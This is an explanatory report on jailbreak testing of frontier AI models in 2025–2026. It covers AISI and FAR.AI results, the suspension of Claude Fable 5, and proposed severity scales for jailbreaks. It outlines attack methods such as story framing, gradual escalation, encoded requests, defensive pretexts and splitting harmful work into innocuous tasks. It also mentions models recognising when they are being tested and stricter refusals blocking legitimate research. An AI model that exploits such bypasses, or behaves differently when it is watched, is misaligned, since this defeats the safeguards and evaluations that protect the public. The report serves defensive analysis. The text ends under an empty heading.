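Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI tested and released a series of increasingly capable models. For five of these releases, the table compares who tested the safeguards, what the testers found and what happened next.

| Release | Testers | Findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI and outside testers, about 5,000 hours | Benchmark results for jailbreaks about level with earlier models | Three security firms claimed jailbreaks within a day |
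| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI, among others | A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, after six hours of expert work | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the fix |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | OpenAI's automated search, four private teams and AISI | Universal jailbreaks, including some from AISI in every round | OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks, and AISI expected to find more |
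| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated search and four private teams | New jailbreaks from OpenAI's search, none from the private teams that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI added safeguards against the new jailbreaks |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | OpenAI, among others | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI made the models refuse more high-risk requests |

### GPT-5 and the claims of three security firms

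OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after training it with a new method called "safe-completion", which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe. Earlier training had mainly taught models to answer or refuse. An OpenAI spokesperson said staff and outsiders had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. A hundred thousand users spending three minutes each would total the same number of hours.

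Within a day of GPT-5's release, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it. NeuralTrust used three messages, asking GPT-5 to expand on a story and then to describe what the characters were using. Tenable used four, in an attack similar to Crescendo in which the user posed as a history student and kept asking for more detail. Both firms said they had obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. SPLX reported that it had jailbroken GPT-5 with a request that had hyphens between the letters and was presented as a decryption puzzle.

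These were all old ideas. Users had wrapped forbidden requests in stories on ChatGPT's first day, and researchers had published attacks with disguised text in 2023 and Crescendo in 2024. OpenAI's testers must have known about them, so the number of possible variations explains the failures better than a new technique would.

The outputs weren't very dangerous. A Molotov cocktail is a simple petrol bomb, and the TranslatorBot prompt had already produced instructions for one on GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. Such instructions break OpenAI's rules but give an attacker little that a web search wouldn't. They are also weak evidence about the safeguards for more dangerous subjects. OpenAI had arranged for AISI to start testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those on GPT-5, but none of the three firms' reported results concerned biology.

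All three firms sell security products or services, so they benefit when a famous new model looks unsafe, especially if they report it first. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without any safety instructions in the system prompt, and 57.1% with basic ones. The lower score attracts more attention, but a careful business wouldn't use GPT-5 without safety instructions. SC Media relayed the firms' claims without independently checking the model's answers.

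The claims are still plausible, because OpenAI's own tests before release showed no clear improvement in resistance to published jailbreaks. In the GPT-5 system card, the company reported that the model did about as well on StrongREJECT as two older models, o3 and GPT-4o.

### An old pretext in an espionage campaign

The three firms were demonstrating a weakness, but in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which real attackers had misled Claude into helping them. The attackers claimed the work was defensive and split it into tasks that revealed little of its overall purpose.

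The false claim has the same form as the "filter improvement mode" prompt of December 2022. It works better in cybersecurity than in most subjects because people who make it there are so often telling the truth. A company protecting its network needs to look for the same faults as an intruder, and the model can't verify who owns the network. A model that refused every such request would be useless to defenders.

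Splitting up the work makes the claim easier to believe. Suppose a burglar asks one locksmith how a certain lock works, another how long its alarm takes to sound, and a third when the street is quiet. Each could answer honestly without knowing they were helping with a burglary. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has the same problem, and making it more accurate doesn't help much, because the harmful information is in the combination of answers.

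OpenAI's later safeguards address both parts of this attack. The company runs access programmes for security researchers and verifies their identity before giving them more help with sensitive work, so a claim in the prompt is no longer enough. Automated systems also look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI still treats the combination as an unresolved risk, and its threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes harmful workflows that users build from permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products, as well as attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

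### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI couldn't verify

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in spring 2026, and its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools and carries out a task over many turns.

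This result is much more serious than getting a model to provide a recipe for a petrol bomb. The attackers used one method for the whole set of requests, and it kept working through long tasks, which matters because breaking into a system usually takes many steps. The result covers only the requests on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI had chosen them as examples of what its safeguards should stop.

Six hours is less than the 33 hours that Anthropic estimated as the minimum for the winners of its 2025 public challenge. The two figures shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because the tests differed in subject, in the information testers had, and in what counted as success. The six hours also don't include the years of practice that AISI's team already had.

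OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration fault, so AISI couldn't confirm that the final safeguards stopped the attack. The fix may have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI had verified it, so customers and regulators could tell only that OpenAI had tried to fix the problem. Even a successful retest would have covered only that jailbreak and perhaps its close variants.

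### 700,000 hours of automated search on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as a family of three models, with Sol as the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguard testing that the company called more intensive than the testing for any earlier release.

The safeguards began with a fast classifier that checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity or biological and chemical dangers. If it did, a second model reasoned about the exchange and blocked replies that broke the rules. On the two larger models, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the chat model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's linear probe does. When these detected signs of a harmful answer, the system stopped showing the user new text until a separate check cleared or blocked the answer.

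OpenAI's programs searched for universal jailbreaks using several methods, including reinforcement learning. The search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, or about 80 years of work for a single A100 processor.

OpenAI tested whether a jailbreak was useful to an attacker by trying it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of actions. The table shows how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol completed with the best universal jailbreak that the automated search found.

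| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected Sol's ability. By Nikolić and colleagues' formula, its jailbreak tax was only 0.7%. That left only the safeguards to stop the attack, and after OpenAI's changes they did. But the last row measures resistance to an attack that OpenAI had already studied and patched against, so it is poor evidence of how the safeguards would do against a new one.

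Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them grey-box access, which means they had more information than a customer gets. They could read the second model's reasoning about why it had blocked or allowed a reply, and see the classifiers' decisions immediately. They could therefore learn far more about each failure than they would from a refusal alone. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

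### What AISI found in GPT-5.6

AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Its experts attacked the safeguards, OpenAI made changes, and they tried again. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI confirmed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round so far. AISI often developed them within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding software faults and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its ability on public benchmarks.

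OpenAI was more cautious about AISI's findings than about those of the private teams. It wrote that by the launch of GPT-5.6 it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model knowing this, as it had released GPT-4 in 2023 knowing of two jailbreaks that still worked.

OpenAI gave no success rates for AISI's jailbreaks, so they can't be compared exactly with OpenAI's best automated attack, which had a 10% success rate. But in a few hours, experts evidently found serious weaknesses that remained despite a very large automated search. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 competition, people had also found weaknesses that a program missed.

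AISI's task may also have been easier because its attacks involved cybersecurity. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Many legitimate cybersecurity requests look like attacks, so a stricter monitor would block more defenders. The rates don't measure how often real attacks get through, since the examples were harder than ordinary traffic, but they do suggest that OpenAI had less room to tighten the monitor for cybersecurity, where AISI kept succeeding.

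In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks over several turns, with the outer safeguards off, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. It gave safe replies to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but refused far fewer harmless ones. GPT-5.6's protection against jailbreaks therefore depended heavily on the new layers around the model.

### Do long attacks become exponentially harder?

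OpenAI accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aimed to make them hard to find. It worried less about jailbreaks that work on only one task. It argued that a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak.

Whether they do depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an operation has $n$ steps and each attempt at a step has an independent chance $q$ of getting past the safeguards. If a refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning, the average number of attempts needed is

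$$\frac{q^{-n}-1}{1-q}$$

With 20 steps and a 50% chance at each, that is about 2.1 million attempts. But if the attacker can simply try the refused step again, the average is

$$\frac{n}{q}$$

which is only 40. The cost then rises in proportion to the number of steps.

Retrying is often easy. The Crescendo program, for example, deleted each refused question from the conversation and asked another. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when repeated refusals have consequences, such as a suspended account or a stricter setting for that user, both of which OpenAI has. It also says it may ban accounts for repeated attempts to chain attacks, in which case the first formula would describe a persistent attacker more closely.

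A good universal jailbreak avoids the problem. If it works 99% of the time at each step, the attacker needs 20 to 23 attempts on average under either rule. AISI's finding that its jailbreaks supported long tasks therefore matters more than the number of separate requests they unlocked.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

On 29 July, less than three weeks after the release of GPT-5.6, FAR.AI published its leaderboard. It had applied the same attacks to four leading models, so their results can be compared, whereas each company usually tests its own model in its own way.

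The researchers started from more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. A combination might put a request into a role-play and then encode it. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 more that experts had helped to design. The harmful requests covered five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one area.

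| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. Expert guidance also made a large difference on Grok, where about 6% of random combinations produced a universal jailbreak, compared with about 77% of expert-guided ones. Someone who knows which published techniques work well together can therefore usually break a weakly protected model without inventing new ones.

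FAR.AI credited the better results to several independent layers of protection, since an attack had to get past all of them. It described its attacks as a minimum that leading models should withstand, and left out more complex and expensive methods that adapt to the target. It warned that finding no universal jailbreaks in a model during the test doesn't certify the model as secure. It also didn't measure how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

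The result for Claude Fable 5, which was the subject of a separate dispute over jailbreaks in 2026, needs the same caution as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How GPT-5.6 could pass one test and fail another

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attempts on Sol. The definition of "universal" can't explain the difference, because FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters is fairly loose and should have made success easier.

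The tests differed mainly in the kind of attack. One used 1,000 random combinations of FAR.AI's published techniques, and none succeeded. That gives a usual upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the success rate, but only for random combinations of those techniques. AISI's experts instead studied the safeguards and designed an attack to fit them.

AISI also knew much more about its target. Suppose two people try to get a bookseller's assistant to reveal the ending of a detective novel. One tries a long list of tricks from the internet. The other can read the shop's rules for the filter and, after every attempt, sees a note explaining what triggered it. The second person may succeed within a few attempts, while the first may use up the whole list without success. The bookseller would learn from the first person's failure that common tricks no longer work, and from the second person's success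 that the filter can still be bypassed.

The timing probably matters too. AISI tested largely before launch, while OpenAI was still changing the safeguards, and OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks by the time customers got the model. FAR.AI published almost three weeks later and may have tested a version with stronger safeguards. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks again.

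The $14,200 figure is therefore a lower limit on the cost of FAR.AI's method and a poor guide to the cost of the cheapest jailbreak. At $520 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's top bounty, the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,100. An outsider would need longer without AISI's access, and few people have its experts' skill. But someone with that skill might spend less than FAR.AI did on its failed search.

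FAR.AI's result is more relevant to the risk from attackers with no special skill, who are likely to copy published techniques. A state or a well-funded criminal group could hire people who work more like AISI. OpenAI's threat model includes both kinds of attacker, so a good result against unskilled attackers doesn't make up for a bad one against well-funded groups.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, so a jailbreak could do more damage than on GPT-5.6. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's own refusals improved greatly, after barely changing in the previous release.

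OpenAI measured this with a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, including its own GPT-Red. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help, with classifiers and other outer safeguards turned off.

| Subject of the attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
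| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models look worse here than they would in a neutral test, because OpenAI had told the attacker models to write prompts that got past earlier GPT models. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise the attackers used in its training, OpenAI had another attacker write half the prompts. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those in training. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the improvement is real, though all the attackers came from OpenAI.

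Cybersecurity was again the weakest subject. A model that resists 91.5% of single attacks would resist ten independent attacks in a row only 41% of the time. The outer safeguards would have to stop the attacks that got through.

OpenAI also tested the complete system. It first replayed old jailbreaks and found no significant loss of protection. Neither the earlier jailbreaks for cyberattacks nor systematic variations on known attacks succeeded on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write working exploits. Automated searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks that got help developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the card.

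The reported GPU-hours can't be used to judge whether Astra had more or less testing than GPT-5.6. The figure for Astra, about 200,000 compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6, covers only one part of this search and leaves out the computing used by the attacker models. OpenAI also said that its newer attackers found more for the same amount of computing.

Four private organisations attacked the safeguards with grey-box access, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These required a jailbreak to unlock a meaningful range of forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then assessed how capable the model remained. The criteria are sensible for finding the most dangerous attacks, but they may exclude narrower jailbreaks or ones that made Astra much less capable. OpenAI didn't say how many of those there were.

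AISI doesn't appear in the card's account of jailbreak testing. This matters because AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, while OpenAI was able to fix everything the private teams found. If AISI had attacked Astra with the same access and failed, that would have been much stronger evidence of progress than the private teams' result. No AISI attempt has been published, so Astra's improvement against the most successful known testers is unproven.

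SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, sent the protected version of Astra harmful and harmless requests to see whether its safeguards could tell them apart. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. The harmful requests it didn't refuse weren't all equally dangerous. SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 gave to such requests varied a good deal in risk.

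OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal rule to accounts that the company's systems flag as high-risk. Astra refuses many requests from these accounts that it would answer for an ordinary user. If the monitoring identifies the right accounts, this makes repeated jailbreak attempts harder without imposing the stricter rule on everyone.

### GPT-6.2: resistance falls again

The next release showed that later models don't necessarily keep a gain in resistance. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, covering new versions of Astra and Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests, both models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra.

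In this case, the testing found a fault, and OpenAI responded before release by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had collected the first ChatGPT jailbreaks in 2022, welcomed the plain admission in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but described the problem as only partly mitigated.

Setting a stricter rule about what to refuse is different from training a model to recognize disguised harmful requests. The stricter rule should help against attackers whose requests are close to what is allowed, such as those who present an attack as routine security research, because the model now refuses more of that research. It may help much less against a jailbreak that stops the model from applying its rules at all.

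Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledged the stricter defaults limit some legitimate research into software faults. It also reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to reserve its less restrictive settings for a smaller group of approved users.

The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI had already observed this in GPT-6 Astra when testing whether the model would misbehave on its own. OpenAI hasn't shown that this affects jailbreak tests. But if a model refuses more readily when a prompt looks like a test, it will do better in tests before release than with customers, and more hours of the same testing won't reveal the difference.

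## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on 9 June 2026. The model was withdrawn after the US government learned of a jailbreak that bypassed its safeguards and restricted access to it on 12 June. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Within five months Anthropic and an industry body had each proposed one.

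### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got completely past Fable's safeguards would have the same ability.

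In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. The US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, which some customers disliked. Anthropic told the government about the release date several times and the government didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

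Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. By 12 June it had received several reports of possible jailbreaks. It called some of the reported answers entirely harmless and the rest minor findings that gave users nothing specific to Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In general terms, they presented the search as ordinary repair work. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had also told Claude that their work was defensive, but Amazon's researchers were testing the model and reported their findings.

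### The shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report, sources told Axios. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what it was. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by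 Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had needed no such approval before the suspension. A person familiar with the matter had already described the arrangement to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

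### The dispute over severity

The government's reasons are known mostly through anonymous officials. According to Anthropic, the government's letter didn't explain the concern, and by the evening of 12 June the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. One official said the administration didn't regard other companies' models as threats because none was as capable as Mythos, and that models at that level or above would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

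Anthropic answered by repeating Amazon's tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the single exploit. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from using Fable for the tasks in the report.

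Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, agreed. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. In her view, the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and defenders need AI models to answer them to keep up with attackers. She was an outside expert, but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the jailbreak as "minor" at most, while admitting that Techzine knew very little about the details.

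The retest is good evidence that these particular answers weren't dangerous. But the officials seem to have worried about what else the same method could get from a model as capable as Mythos, which is hard to judge from easy flaws. A more informative test would apply the method to software with a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that the method "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but didn't describe such a test. The officials who spoke to Axios offered no evidence that the method could produce anything more dangerous.

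Anthropic's account also became less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that Fable had written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's own list of activities that Fable should block includes developing exploits, so the exploit code is harder to dismiss than a list of known flaws. However, defenders routinely write short demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, and such code can be far from a finished attack.

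Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. That would probably be true if the rule applied to every model, but the official quoted by Axios had described a rule for models at Mythos's level. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. The government had left that model available. The administration evidently cared more about the model's capabilities than about how extensively a jailbreak had defeated its safeguards.

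This also explains how the tests before release could be accurate and still fail to prevent the crisis. Anthropic's published result concerned universal jailbreaks and left open whether someone could reach a dangerous ability with a narrower jailbreak. That possibility alarmed officials three days later.

### The safety margin

The dispute was partly about whether Amazon had bypassed a safeguard against anything harmful. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

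The margin exists because much cybersecurity work is "dual use", meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. After Fable's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find easily | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
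| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

A wider margin catches more harmful requests, but when such requests are rare, it also blocks many more legitimate ones for each harmful one it catches. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A narrow margin blocks 90 of them, along with 0.5% of the legitimate requests. A wide margin blocks 99 of them, along with 5% of the legitimate requests. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why users complained about Fable's safeguards even before the suspension.

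The margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, and a request for malware scores 0.9. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.5, an attacker needs a disguise that lowers the score by 0.4. If it blocks everything above 0.2, the disguise has to lower the score by 0.7. A harmless request with a score of 0.25 needs only a slight change of wording to get through the stricter classifier, so most of the jailbreaks people find will probably be for harmless requests.

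Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how much they let a user obtain. Suppose the bookseller wants to keep the murderer's name secret and, as a safety margin, has the classifier block every question about the last three chapters. A trick that gets the assistant to describe the dinner in the final chapter is a minor jailbreak, because the answer falls within that margin and spoils nothing. A trick that reveals the murderer in that one novel is a narrow harmful jailbreak, and one that reveals the ending of any novel in the shop is a universal jailbreak.

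Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category. This is plausible for the vulnerabilities Amazon found, since other models could find them too. GPT-5.5 could do so without a bypass, so asking for them was a jailbreak on Fable 5 only because Anthropic had set stricter rules. A developer that blocks more harmless requests will therefore receive more reports of minor jailbreaks, and a simple count would make its model look less safe.

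### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter aimed at one technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

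Like OpenAI's result for the improved GPT-5.6 safeguards, the 99% figure measures resistance only to a known attack, not to a version of Amazon's method adapted to the new classifier.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The repair may therefore have changed very little about what a user could get for the tasks in Amazon's report. It would matter much more if the method could also have been used to get something that only Fable could do.

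The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how often this happens but said it would try to reduce these false alarms. Going by Anthropic's own account of the bypass, the fix did little to prevent harm, yet it disrupted customers' ordinary work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but the public learned of its judgment from Anthropic, without test results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards Fable had when officials demanded its withdrawal.

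Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help the testers, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. It said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned. The company had worked on the draft with Glasswing partners and presented it as a basis for discussion. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

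- Capability gain ($c$) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The highest score, 4, requires expert-level output, or a large increase in an expert's speed, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth ($b$) is the range of targets and kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
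- Ease of weaponization ($w$) is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability ($d$) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might produce work that would impress a professional hacker but require hours of careful prompting by someone who knows language models well. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that produces many false leads scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell useful leads from false ones.

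The assessor then adds the scores, unless the capability gain is zero:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ c + b + w + d & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

The total $S$ determines the initial level. Anthropic intends each level to be "several times more serious" than the one below. If that means three times, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one, and if it means five times, 125 times as serious. Anthropic didn't choose a number, so the levels rank jailbreaks by priority but don't measure expected damage.

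An assessor can raise the initial level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix, a dangerous combination with other known weaknesses, or a single output that is serious enough on its own. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a demonstration of SQL injection (a common attack on databases) taken from ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

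Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 under this method. Anthropic's retest implies no capability gain, so the scoring would stop there, however simple the technique was. But if an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, all the other scores would count too, and it would score high for ease of weaponization and perhaps for discoverability. The government and Anthropic could therefore reach quite different levels on the same scale.

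### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to log a short piece of text.

The same model output can receive different ratings at different times, depending on what other tools can find. If a jailbroken model had found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it, the capability gain would have been large, since the attacker would have had a secret way into a great many servers. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the attacker would gain nothing because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

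The 2021 case also shows why Anthropic lets assessors raise a level. If the jailbreak had worked only for finding Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and if it had also taken months to develop, 0 for discoverability. Its total might have been modest even though the flaw threatened servers around the world. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this situation, a new and serious vulnerability in widely used software.

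Hindsight makes the example simpler than a real assessment. The assessor in 2021 would have had to establish that no other tool could find the flaw, and a few failed attempts with other models wouldn't prove that. Testers can also make the opposite mistake of overrating a weaker model, which may find a flaw easily when pointed to the right file but miss it in a million lines of code. Anthropic didn't publish how much guidance it gave the weaker models when it repeated Amazon's tasks.

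### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it is meant to give developers and researchers a common way to rank cyber jailbreaks and decide which to fix first. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

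The framework resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software vulnerabilities. It groups capability gain and capability scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. Each of the four gets a score from 0 to 3, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
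|---|---|---|
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Usual company policies and security ratings apply |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output or much faster expert work, with severe consequences | About the same ability as the model without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
| Easiest to use | Works on a single prompt or within one or two tries | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
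| Hardest to discover | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure |

The two systems are very similar. Tom's Hardware also noted the similarity, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Both use a baseline that rises as other tools improve. In the Forum's system, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic is worth little to an attacker who can already buy the same service on the black market. It scores higher if the model produces a better attack than the attacker could buy.

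Anthropic's and the Forum's ratings differ most in how they define the highest capability gain. Anthropic's definition depends on what an expert could do with the answers. The Forum's, as Tom's Hardware describes it, compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. For a model like Mythos, the two would usually agree. But a perfect jailbreak of a weak model restores everything the model can do and may still offer nothing that existing tools don't, so it seems to fit the Forum's descriptions of both the highest and the lowest score. Since the Forum gives capability gain priority over the other scores, the comparison with existing tools presumably comes first.

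### Who decides the score

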